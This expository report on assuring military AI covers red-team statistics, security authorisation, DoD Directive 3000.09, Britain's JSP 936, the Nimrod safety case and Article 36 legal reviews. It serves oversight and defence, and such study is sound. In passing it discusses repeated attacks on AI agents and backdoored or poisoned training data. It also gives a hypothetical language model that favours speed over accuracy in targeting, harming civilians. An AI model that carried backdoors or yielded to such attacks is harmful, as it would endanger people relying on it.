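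Later reports from the operational test office (DOT&E) describe similar problems. DOT&E wrote in its fiscal year 2022 report that shortages of staff and resources still limited its ability to use red teams that imitate hostile states. The following year, it combined several red teams into a single opposing force for exercises at major commands, and the teams again found weaknesses that could disrupt missions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates six of twelve systems as survivable, or able to withstand the threats they were likely to face. Four were not survivable and two were only partly so, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities.

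In the previous nine years the office had rated 40 of 132 systems, or 30 percent, as survivable. The rise to 50 percent may not reflect progress, because two fewer successes among the twelve systems would have brought the figure close to the old average. The office also assesses different systems each year, against physical as well as cyber threats. Some networks and subsystems were still off limits to testers in 2025. At an Air Force command centre, the new software was present during a cyber test, but operational constraints, administrators' decisions and a lack of support from the programme office kept the team from collecting usable data on it.

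### From a finding to a failure rate

A single well-documented failure can disprove a claim that a system never fails in that way. If a contractor promises that nobody can approach the robot unseen, one Marine who does so in a cardboard box proves the promise false. But many decisions depend on less absolute claims, such as how often a system fails. A commander may accept a detector that misses one intruder in fifty if sentries are watching the same ground, and the Marine's success does not help to estimate that rate.

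Even a rare failure can do a lot of harm in a widely used system. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. A crowd of 200 people who each hold ten conversations and ask ordinary questions has less than a one-in-five chance of seeing it. If military clinics hold 50,000 conversations a month, they can expect dangerous advice in about five of them. This is one reason to have the crowd search for failures instead of using the system normally, even though the results then don't give a reliable estimate of the failure rate in normal use.

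A low success rate per attempt can be misleading when a deliberate attacker can keep trying. If an attack on an AI agent works 2 percent of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. A developer could truthfully report that the agent resists 98 percent of attacks, even though an enemy with an automated tool could expect to get through within minutes. The official therefore needs to know how many attempts an enemy could make before someone noticed, and whether each failure would make the next attempt harder. Attempts are seldom fully independent. Repeating a kind of message that the agent always rejects achieves nothing, but an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the calculation implies.

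Counts of findings also grow with effort. DOT&E told GAO that longer tests generally find more vulnerabilities than shorter ones, and that teams with little time look for the easiest way in instead of listing every weakness. A short list may therefore mean a secure system or a short test. Comparing the lists of two teams that worked separately gives a rough way to tell which. Suppose each team finds 20 flaws in the tank finder and only five appear on both lists. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's flaws, which suggests that it found about a quarter of all the flaws, so there may be around 80. If 18 appear on both lists, the total may be only slightly above 20. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but both teams tend to find the obvious ones, which makes the estimate too low. Neither team may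 have the skills to find a backdoor at all, so a team that finds nothing has not measured the remaining risk.

A repair to a language model may leave most of the problem in place, as with the tank finder retrained on one roof panel. Developers often try to correct a model's behaviour by adding instructions that the user does not see. The bounty winner doubted that this could remove a bias learned from the training data. In one of his tests, he prompted the model to choose a diverse group for a fictitious medical project, but the model still tended to pick young men. This is one person's experience with one open-source model from early 2024, so it does not show that such instructions always fail.

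Some organisations do not fix the vulnerabilities that testers find. One team in GAO's review found that a programme had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and used the same weaknesses to take control again. Programme officials said they had found a solution but a contractor's error had kept it from being put in place.

### Can red-teaming become a show of safety?

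Cases like this support the criticism that an organisation can use red-teaming to appear careful without becoming safer. Feffer and colleagues asked in the title of a 2024 paper whether red-teaming for generative AI was a "silver bullet or security theater". An organisation can choose a friendly team, give it a narrow task and announce a large number of findings. A large number sounds like evidence of thoroughness and a small one like evidence of safety, but an official can't learn from either what the developer changed.

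The medical pilot is open to part of this criticism. The department publicised the number of participants and findings, but not how severe the findings were or how many it had confirmed. But it did not present the exercise as proof that the models were safe. Matthew Johnson, who led the work for the CDAO, called it a "pathfinder" for a technology still at the stage of pilots and experiments. Such a project can be worthwhile for what it teaches the organisers, as long as nobody later cites it as approval for clinical use.

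Kennedy and colleagues, who include staff of Humane Intelligence, cite the theatre paper and concede that red-teaming is not a complete solution and that the field lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. They argue that weak exercises should be opened to outsiders, partly because the standard lists of AI harms are too general to guide tests in a particular setting. A military nurse, for example, may know which errors in a patient's notes would go unnoticed on a busy ward, whereas a general list would include only "inaccurate information". Kennedy and colleagues add that a 2024 exercise with the government of Singapore, covering nine countries and languages, supplied data for new benchmarks.

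This is a good reply to the complaint that red teams are too close to the developer. It is less convincing on repair, because a crowd has no more power than an in-house team to make a developer fix anything. It also comes from people whose organisation runs such exercises. A sceptical official could reasonably ask for the definition of a finding, the number of attempts, the severity of each confirmed failure and the results of a second round of attacks after the repairs. The second round matters most because it can show whether the repairs were made. In GAO's example, another team's attack revealed that 19 of the 20 vulnerabilities had not been fixed.

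## What does a compliance audit check before a system is fielded?

A compliance audit checks whether the people who built and tested a system did what the rules require, and whether their records match the system that troops will use. In GAO's example of the 20 vulnerabilities, an auditor could have found the missing repairs without attacking the system, by asking for the record of each repair and inspecting a few of them directly. Two of the main American checks before fielding are a cybersecurity authorisation and, for some autonomous weapons, a review by senior officials. Britain relies heavily on safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting, although the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft was badly flawed.

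### The parts of an audit

An audit begins with criteria, the rules the auditor checks the system against. One criterion for the tank finder might be that no training image appears in the test set. Auditors should agree on whether this is met, because an image is either in both sets or it isn't. They could easily disagree about whether the training images represent the theatre well enough. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on discussions about certifying AI in machinery, identifies the same difficulty in judging whether a whole safety argument is acceptable. It adds that auditors need a high level of expertise in both safety and data science.

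The auditor then gathers evidence from documents, interviews and the system itself. A developer's assurance that it kept the two sets of images apart is weak evidence, and the auditor can get stronger evidence from a program that searches both sets for matches.

Auditors can rarely read every record, so they take samples. Suppose the tank finder's developer bought 2,000 batches of images and cannot show where 100 of them came from. An auditor who checks 60 batches at random has about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the 100. If only ten batches lack a known source, the chance falls to about 25 percent. An enemy might need to tamper with only one batch, so the auditor should also pick some batches that look risky, such as those from a new supplier.

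For each finding, the auditor records which criterion the developer failed to meet, what the auditor saw and why it matters. The developer then proposes a corrective action with a deadline, and the auditor should check the fix on the system instead of accepting a note that the work is done. Finally, a named official signs off, accepting the remaining risk for a particular version and use. If the developer retrains the tank finder a week later, the sign-off does not cover the new version on the drones.

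### What makes an AI system auditable?

In conventional software, an auditor can follow a requirement down to the code that carries it out. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a British directive usually called JSP 936, acknowledges that machine learning often breaks this chain. The directive therefore requires developers to demonstrate that the learning algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement. This makes four kinds of record especially important:

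| Record | What an auditor can check with it | The risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance: who collected each image, where, and who has handled it since | Whether an untrusted person could have altered the data | Poisoned or unlawfully obtained data may go unnoticed |
| Version records for the model, its data and its settings | Whether the drones carry the version that passed the tests | A good test report may describe a different model |
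| Test logs, including failed runs | Whether the reported error rate follows from the trials | The developer can report only its best run |
| A stated use | Whether the trials resembled the planned missions | Nobody can say which tests would be enough |

JSP 936 requires most of these records. Developers must document the data's history from collection until the AI uses it, and control changes to the data as strictly as changes to the software. They must also set aside verification data for a separate team to use when checking the finished model. Every model for real-world use must come with information such as its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses.

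Records are easier to audit if they support specific claims. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the US Department of Defense's needs, proposes organising all evidence around explicit "assurance claims", from the history of the training data to cybersecurity test reports. If the tank finder's developer claims that nobody can replace the model using a stolen maintenance password, the claim should be linked to the report of a test in which someone tried. An auditor can then quickly see which claims lack evidence.

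Commercial suppliers may regard their data and methods as trade secrets. The workshop report suggests dividing the argument into modules so that a supplier can keep the inner part of its module confidential. The auditor then has to trust that part without seeing it, even though it may matter most. JSP 936 advises teams to settle access to data, algorithms and models in the contract, while the ministry can still choose another supplier.

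### Security authorisation

An authorisation to operate is a US official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running a system on a government network. The process behind it, the Risk Management Framework, has seven steps. The system's owners prepare, categorise the system by the harm a security breach could do, select security controls and put them in place. An assessor checks the controls, an authorising official decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the owners monitor the system in use.

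A control is a safeguard, such as a rule that only two named engineers may send new models to the drones. To check it, an assessor would read the access list, ask the engineers how they work in practice, and try to send a model from someone else's account. The attempt is needed because installed controls do not always work, as GAO found in its review of weapons cybersecurity. If it succeeds, the owners can fix the flaw, or the official can accept it for a time and authorise the system anyway, perhaps on condition that the drones stay off the main network.

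Checks designed for ordinary software may miss threats that are specific to AI. A server can have strong passwords and encrypted links while the images stored on it contain a backdoor. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the research organisation MITRE, sets out a systematic way to identify such threats when selecting and assessing controls. The Pentagon issued its own guidance in July 2025, the second version of the *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025). Even with well-chosen controls, an authorisation provides almost no information about how many tanks the software misses.

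*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls federal cybersecurity compliance a major barrier between the best American technology and the troops who need it. It notes complaints that authorisation is slow, duplicative and ineffective. In September 2025 the department introduced a replacement framework, after months of promises to "blow up" the old one, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*. Its five phases are design, build, test, onboarding and operations. The official chart, the *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, assigns each of the old steps to one of these phases, so an assessor still evaluates the system before an official authorises it.

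The Department of War says the new framework will rely more on automation, continuous monitoring and tests based on real threats. Such tests should reveal more than a review of documents. The department also wants programmes to reuse one another's assessments, which saves work but is safe only where the systems and their surroundings match. For example, an assessor's approval of the tank finder on a server at headquarters does not cover the radio link of a drone that runs the same software.

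### The senior review of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff make the second decision. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists supports them.

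Whether a weapon needs the review depends largely on who selects its targets. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, is exempt. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, so a missile that an operator sends against one is semi-autonomous. A missile that searches an area for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model is not a specific group.

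Three kinds of autonomous weapon are also exempt:

- weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft, or bases with people in them, against sudden or mass attacks, if an operator supervises them and they engage only equipment;
- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, under the same two conditions;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

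The directive does not apply to cyber tools, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Software that only points out possible targets to an operator does not make a weapon autonomous. The tank finder would therefore probably not need senior review, even if artillery fired on its detections, and neither would most decision-support systems. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must ensure that department guidance requires programmes to document why a weapon is exempt. An auditor can compare that document with how units plan to use the weapon.

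For a weapon that does need approval, the three officials must verify seven things before fielding:

1. Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls and the training allow people to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force and to follow the law of war.
2. The weapon has the required safety features, cybersecurity and protection against tampering, and someone is monitoring for changes in its environment, data or use that could make it fail.
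3. Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.
4. Operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine, and use them to understand what the weapon can and cannot do.
5. Trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off.
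6. Any use of AI will be consistent with the department's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI.
7. Lawyers have completed a legal review.

An auditor can easily confirm that the legal review exists or that testers simulated jamming, but judging whether the results are good enough is much harder because the directive sets no maximum error rate. Under the directive, testing should be proportionate to the possible consequences of an unintended attack or of interference by outsiders. Two careful officials could disagree about whether to field a weapon that picks the wrong target once in 200 engagements.

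A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. If officials approved a drone that hunts radars in the desert, a version that hunts tanks or operates in cities would probably need a new review. It is less clear whether retraining the drone on 5,000 new pictures of radars changes its algorithms "substantially", which the directive does not define. Either way, the military service must test the retrained version to make sure that critical safety features still work.

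An enemy may also change its methods while the drone stays the same. The directive requires the service to watch for such changes and test again if necessary, but it does not clearly require another senior review. Senior officials may therefore never learn that the conditions on which they based their approval have changed.

### JSP 936 and safety cases

The British directive covers weapons as well as planning tools, object recognition in reconnaissance, and language models used in personnel work. It does not cover common office software whose output carries little risk. The tank finder would fall under the directive even on an unarmed drone.

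Each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, based on how likely harm is and how serious it would be. The most serious cases go to the ministry's second permanent under-secretary (a senior civil servant) or, exceptionally, to ministers. The armed service or other organisation that wants the system can approve minor and moderate risks itself. The rating reflects residual risk, assuming safeguards work as intended, so a team that overestimates its safeguards may get a lower rating and review by a less senior official. An auditor should test the safeguards before accepting the rating.

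Every year, the boards of the UK Ministry of Defence's main organisations must send the under-secretary statements of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. Each organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. All the major ones have done so, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, which summarises the ministry's 2025 progress report.

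These appointments are easier to verify than the quality of the work. In its cover note to JSP 936, the ministry describes the document as in many ways an "aiming point" because many supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. The second part of JSP 936 contains a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, but the public cannot read it, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a research tool made with the ministry's science laboratory, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the ratings are.

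JSP 936 also requires teams to include any safety risks from AI in the safety case for the wider system. A safety case has a claim, an argument and evidence. For the tank finder, the claim might be that a false detection will not cause artillery to fire on a bus. The argument might be that the software rarely marks buses as tanks and that an analyst checks every mark. The evidence would include the software's error rate and a trial in which analysts caught nearly all the false marks. An independent auditor would ask whether those analysts were as busy as analysts in a real battle.

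A team can also argue that the AI is no riskier than the people or equipment it replaces. This argument is reasonable, since human analysts also mistake buses for tanks, but an auditor should reject it if the army hasn't measured how often they do.

The most detailed public guidance on checking such arguments comes from aviation. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, from Britain's military flying regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, gives auditors open questions to ask at each stage, such as when the intended use was last reviewed, whether actual use deviates from it, and how far the eventual users helped to write the supporting documents. The regulator also expects independent assurance of the safety case. The owner may choose who provides it, as long as commercial interests, colleagues or senior officers do not unduly influence that person.

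Allies may eventually share some of this work. The Ministry of Defence wrote in 2024 that NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI and advice on managing risk. The ministry did not describe the criteria or say when the standard would be ready. A common certificate could spare countries from repeating the same checks, but JSP 936 requires British officials to satisfy themselves that foreign AI meets British policy, so they would probably treat a NATO certificate as one piece of evidence.

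### Audits after the fact

Inspectors general, who audit their own departments, and GAO often examine decisions that officials have already made. They do not approve weapons for fielding, but they can compare many programmes and publish their findings. PubKGroup's *JAIC Has More Work To Do in Developing Artificial Intelligence Standards* describes an audit of military AI work by the Pentagon's inspector general. The inspector general concluded that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a predecessor of the CDAO, had more to do on AI standards, and that parts of the department and its contractors needed to put security controls in place.

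The audit dates from before 2022, when the department merged the centre into the CDAO, so it is poor evidence about today's systems. It does show how an outside audit can reveal problems shared across contractors. An inspector general who finds the same control missing at several of them can ask whether the department's rules are at fault, while an auditor who sees only the tank finder might treat the gap as one contractor's mistake.

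### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The Military Aviation Authority's manual notes that the overflow valve and the duct were both working as designed, so an auditor who compared the aircraft with its design would have found nothing wrong with either.

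The safety case was supposed to catch dangers in the design itself. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases between 2001 and 2004, and a ministry project team completed the third in 2005. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

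The review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains how all three organisations failed to address the fatal hazard. BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". The fire risk from the duct, hazard H73, was in both groups. At the handover meetings, BAE gave the impression that the task was finished and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The project team did not read the reports carefully and later classed H73 as tolerable. QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. Many of those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway".

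Parts of the safety case were also wrong about the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority recounts that the safety case listed a fire detection and suppression system in the area where the fire broke out, but the area had none. It stated that the duct was in use only while the engines started, although crews routinely used it throughout flights. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the operational aircraft had a leak about every fortnight. Looking inside the aircraft or asking its crews and maintainers could have revealed each error. Few people at the Nimrods' home base knew that the safety case existed.

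In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) lists auditing the process rather than the substance as a general failing of safety case audits. An auditor who checked only whether the Nimrod project team had a list of hazards, a handover meeting and a signature from its adviser would have found all three. A stricter process audit would still have found problems, because the team had not followed its own safety plan or properly appointed an independent adviser to audit the safety case.

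People could easily make the same mistakes with AI. The tank finder's safety case might rely on a filter that rejects blurred video, even if crews had turned the filter off months earlier because it slowed the software down. An auditor who examined only the developer's copy would see the filter working. To find the problem, the auditor would have to inspect a drone from an operational unit and talk to its crew. Auditors would also need to repeat this check more often than they would for an aircraft, because developers can replace a model overnight.

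### What changed, and why audits still have defenders

The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009). It created the Military Aviation Authority as an independent regulator and introduced duty holders, named people accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. Haddon-Cave also wanted the armed forces to write safety cases themselves instead of paying industry to do it, keep them short, and give front-line crews and maintainers a major role. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming a system was safe.

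The new name did not catch on, and some of the old problems persisted. The regulator's own audits later found that safety cases were often poorly defined and understood, especially while the ministry was buying new equipment. Many still contained evidence but no argument to connect it.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He concluded that the Nimrod's would have prevented the accident if the people who prepared it had worked with proper skill and care. He was judging in hindsight, but his conclusion is plausible because the errors were simple and the fatal hazard was already on BAE's list. Anyone who read that list honestly would have raised the alarm without having to predict how the fire would start.

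It is harder to show that safety cases reduce accidents in general. Sujan and colleagues (2016) describe safety cases as an accepted method in several hazardous industries, but also cite studies that found little evidence that they are effective as a tool for regulators. Such evidence is hard to collect because prevented accidents do not appear in the statistics. The argument for auditing AI is stronger for dangers such as backdoors, which testing cannot rule out.

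## What can a legal weapons review establish about AI?

A legal weapons review is a state's assessment of whether its forces could lawfully use a new weapon or method of warfare. It can establish that a lawful use exists and what conditions that use requires, but not that troops will follow those conditions. When the weapon contains AI, the lawyers conducting the review depend heavily on test results that other people produce.

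### The duty to review

The duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, as reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), requires the state to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A state that buys a weapon from an ally must make its own assessment.

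More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but as of 2019 fewer than 20 were known to carry out reviews, according to figures that Buchan (2026) cites in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*. The true number is uncertain because states usually keep reviews secret.

The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol but review weapons as a matter of policy. The United States denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which can bind states that have not joined a treaty. Some lawyers derive a duty to review weapons from the obligation to "respect and to ensure respect" for the Geneva Conventions, which bind both countries. Goussac and Liivoja argue in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that a state that fields military AI without assessing whether it can be lawful has failed to take a reasonable step to prevent violations. Buchan agrees that this obligation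 requires a review before fielding but considers it narrower than Article 36, which applies from the first study of a weapon and covers all international law that binds the state, including human rights law.

Diplomacy in 2026 did not resolve this disagreement. A UN expert group on autonomous weapons adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript. Turkey, which is also outside the protocol, had stated for the record that the passage on legal reviews applied to each state only to the extent of its existing obligations, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that in November the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference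 falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition.

Each state still judges its own weapons. Some states proposed an international body for the task in the 1970s, but the idea attracted little support, according to Goussac and Liivoja's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025). Governments do compare procedures. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) describes a meeting in Geneva in March 2025 where government experts presented their national practices. Such comparisons can help outsiders judge whether a country has a serious review process, but not whether it reached the right answer about a particular weapon.

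### The reviewer's questions

Suppose the army installs the tank finder in an armed drone that selects and attacks tanks by itself. A reviewer would first ask whether any rule specifically bans or restricts such a weapon, as one treaty bans lasers designed to blind people. Vestner and Borgesano's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (Lieber Institute, 2025) states that no treaty or customary rule currently prohibits AI systems as such. The drone would pass this step unless it carried a banned munition.

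The reviewer then turns to rules that apply to every weapon. One prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and whether a weapon does so usually depends more on its warhead than its software. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon, which he thinks a reviewer should approve only for use against structures and unoccupied vehicles.

Another rule prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that forces cannot direct them at a specific military objective or cannot limit their effects as the law requires. The software matters much more under this rule. If the drone often mistakes tractors for tanks, forces may be unable to use it lawfully in farmland but able to do so in an empty desert. The reviewer might then approve it only for the desert.

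The reviewer judges the weapon in its normal or expected use and does not have to consider every possible misuse. In an attack, commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. These judgements depend on the situation, so commanders usually make them at the time. A drone that chooses its own targets takes over some of these judgements, so Vestner and Borgesano want the review to cover the targeting rules too.

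Some lawyers would add a test of humanity and public conscience, based on a passage in the law of war called the Martens Clause. This test could severely restrict autonomous weapons that target people. Buchan rejects it as a separate test because he finds that states do not treat the clause as one, but he accepts that the clause can help interpret other rules.

### What the lawyers need from the testers

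Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle's use to the conditions in which it works. The reviewer knows what to put on the list only because the testers reported results separately for different conditions instead of as a single average.

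An average error rate can also be low even when the rate for one kind of object is high. Suppose testers show the tank finder 950 civilian cars and 50 tractors, and it marks ten of each as tanks. It has wrongly marked 2 percent of all the civilian vehicles but 20 percent of the tractors. A lawyer who saw only the lower figure might approve the armed drone for use over farmland at harvest time.

A lawyer reviewing the drone could therefore ask the testers for the following:

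| Data | What the lawyer can judge with it |
|---|---|
| False marks for each type of civilian or protected object, such as buses, tractors and ambulances, with the number of trials | Whether the drone can distinguish lawful targets from other objects |
| The same results by terrain, weather, distance, viewing angle and amount of civilian traffic | Where and when the army may use it |
| Errors at each stage, from first detection to final selection | Where a human check or a technical limit would prevent a wrongful attack |
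| Results against decoys and altered civilian vehicles | Whether an enemy could trick the drone into attacking civilians |
| The share of false marks that operators caught while working at a realistic pace | Whether supervision is a real precaution |
| The munition's accuracy and the area it damages | How much civilian harm to expect from a correct attack |
| The software version, the origin of the test data and known failures | Whether the results apply to the drones that troops will use |

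Results for each stage of target selection matter because selection involves more than one decision. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes it as a process that gradually narrows a pool of candidates. If a drone first mistakes a tractor for a vehicle with a gun, and later steps rely on that label, adding more steps may not correct the mistake.

Even complete data do not settle the legal question, because Article 36, like Directive 3000.09, sets no maximum error rate. A reviewer has to decide whether the drone is accurate enough for the planned use, taking into account how many civilian vehicles it will encounter and whether someone can stop an attack. Testers can use statistics to work out how many trials they need to support a claim of a low error rate.

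A large, well-designed trial can make luck an unlikely explanation for good results in the conditions it sampled. Buchan is therefore too pessimistic about such trials in warning that good test results without a technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement". The missing explanation matters more when the army moves the drone somewhere else, because nobody knows which features of the old setting its accuracy depended on. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) makes the related point that combat data may be unsuitable for testing a system that an army will use in a different war.

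If technical experts cannot convince the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, Buchan suggests strict conditions, such as defensive use only, a stable environment or direct human control throughout. If these conditions are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may conclude that the army cannot use the system.

### Is decision-support software a weapon, means or method?

In its original form, the tank finder doesn't attack anything, so it is less clear that Article 36 applies. The protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method". Buchan uses a common definition, under which a means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. This includes software that helps choose targets, even if people make the final decision, but excludes software for mapping terrain or navigating. By this definition, the tank finder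 is a means of warfare if artillery fires at what it detects.

Buchan applies the definition to three Israeli systems. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel suggests buildings and other structures as targets, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. He concludes that all three need review under Article 36. However, he notes that the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, not means and methods more generally. Under that approach, whether software needs review depends largely on whether it is an integral part of a weapon. A targeting sensor inside a missile clearly is, but a program that sends suggestions to a headquarters may not be.

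Goussac and Liivoja want states to base the review on a system's functions rather than on these labels. Under the approach they favour, proposed by the lawyer Damian Copeland, reviewers identify what the system does, ask whether international law regulates any of those functions, and assess whether the system can comply. A tool that recommends targets would get a full assessment, while one that schedules truck repairs would probably need little or none.

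The functional approach suits software better, because an officer can use the same language model to summarise a meeting or rank targets. But it may require reviewers to know human rights law or the law on self-defence as well as the law of war, and many states do not seem to review even conventional weapons. The wider obligation in the Geneva Conventions does not prescribe a procedure, so a government could accept a broader duty and still carry out only a superficial check.

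### When does a change make a system new?

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, but lawyers generally accept that a modified weapon can count as new. Buchan would require another review after a material change. Software that defended a country's own networks would need one if it gained the ability to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel would not. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, similarly distinguishes significant changes from minor ones that do not alter operational effects.

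The UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) sets out a broader rule, under which any change in a system's use or capability leads to further review. Australia's guide extends reviews of autonomous weapons from inception through service. Buchan thinks continuous review goes beyond what Article 36 requires.

The size of a software update is a poor guide to whether it is material. Kwik (2025) notes in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* that changing individual parameters does not fundamentally alter a model's behaviour, so the fear that every adjustment invalidates a review is often overstated. But retraining can introduce new errors even if the system's purpose and code stay the same, so the lawyer needs to compare the old and new versions' test results for each type of object before deciding whether the update is material.

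A system can also become new when people use it differently. Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and operators later adapted it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) call this "intention creep" in *Designing Lawful Military AI* and argue that it should prompt a new review. According to reports cited by Human Rights Watch, by 2026 American forces were using the Maven Smart System with Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, to identify priority targets in Iran and help select munitions. A review that approved a system for finding objects in video would establish very little about whether that use was lawful.

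### Reviewing again after something goes wrong

Sometimes people learn something new about a system even though the system and its use have stayed the same. Kwik imagines an autonomous drone that passes extensive tests, including some on people in typical local clothing. In service it kills several civilians because a traditional pattern, seen from one angle, causes it to misidentify them. The flaw was there from the start, so a rule that requires another review only after a modification would not apply.

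Kwik's second example is a language model that helps officers analyse targets. Under pressure, the officers write urgent requests, and the model responds by favouring speed over accuracy. After a month, an outside organisation reports that many of the approved targets were civilians.

Kwik proposes repeated reviews to deal with such discoveries. Reviewers would treat every approval as provisional, collect data from operations without waiting for complaints, and revise the approval when they learned something important. They might keep the drone out of regions where people wear the pattern. Kwik considers it reasonable to withdraw approval of the language model altogether. Telling officers to write calmly would not be enough, because other moods might also affect the model's output in ways nobody has tested.

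He expects such reviews to take longer than the month in which the harm occurs, so he also wants units to assess systems during use. Operators would use surveillance to check what happened after an attack and respond to any problems. NATO's targeting cycle already ends with an assessment phase, so this would extend an existing practice.

Kwik presents repeated review as good practice, not a current legal duty, because adoption is the last stage listed in Article 36. Some existing rules partly require it. For example, a Belgian rule he quotes requires another evaluation if relevant information appears after a review. Goussac and Liivoja see a firmer legal basis for later assessment in the general duty to ensure respect for the law of war, because that duty continues after a weapon enters service.

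Human Rights Watch objects to armies learning how a system behaves on the battlefield instead of establishing it before fielding. Kwik's proposal does not conflict with this objection, because he assumes that the army has already met its duties to test and review. They could still disagree about how much uncertainty is acceptable when a system is first used. Learning from use also requires someone to notice the errors. If the drone destroys a bus and the unit records the target as a tank, the operational data will make the drone look more accurate than it is.

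Commentators also disagree about who should conduct the later reviews. Vestner and Borgesano suggest Germany's treatment of cyber tools as a possible model, in which legal reviews take place alongside the planning of operations. Lawyers close to an operation know its circumstances and can act quickly. Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers will always have the technical knowledge to review complex AI, or access to experts who do. An army could let field lawyers suspend or restrict a system immediately, then have a specialist team decide whether to restore its approval.

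### Can a system pass review and still be used unlawfully?

Assaad and Dorsey write that Lavender and Gospel "could, in principle, satisfy the formal criteria" of an Article 36 review. This is plausible if the reviewer looks mainly at the software. No treaty bans a program that suggests targets, the program injures nobody by itself, and an army could use its suggestions lawfully if people properly verified each one. Assaad and Dorsey see a greater problem in how forces use such systems, especially the speed and volume of targeting.

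Public evidence is not enough to confirm that either system would pass. Assaad and Dorsey do not assess the systems against the questions a reviewer would ask, and Article 36 does not require Israel to conduct a review. The claim that the systems would pass is also weaker if the reviewer looks closely at their expected use. If an army plans to generate more targets than its analysts can check, hurried approval is part of the expected use rather than a later misuse. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot use lack of time to excuse skipping precautions.

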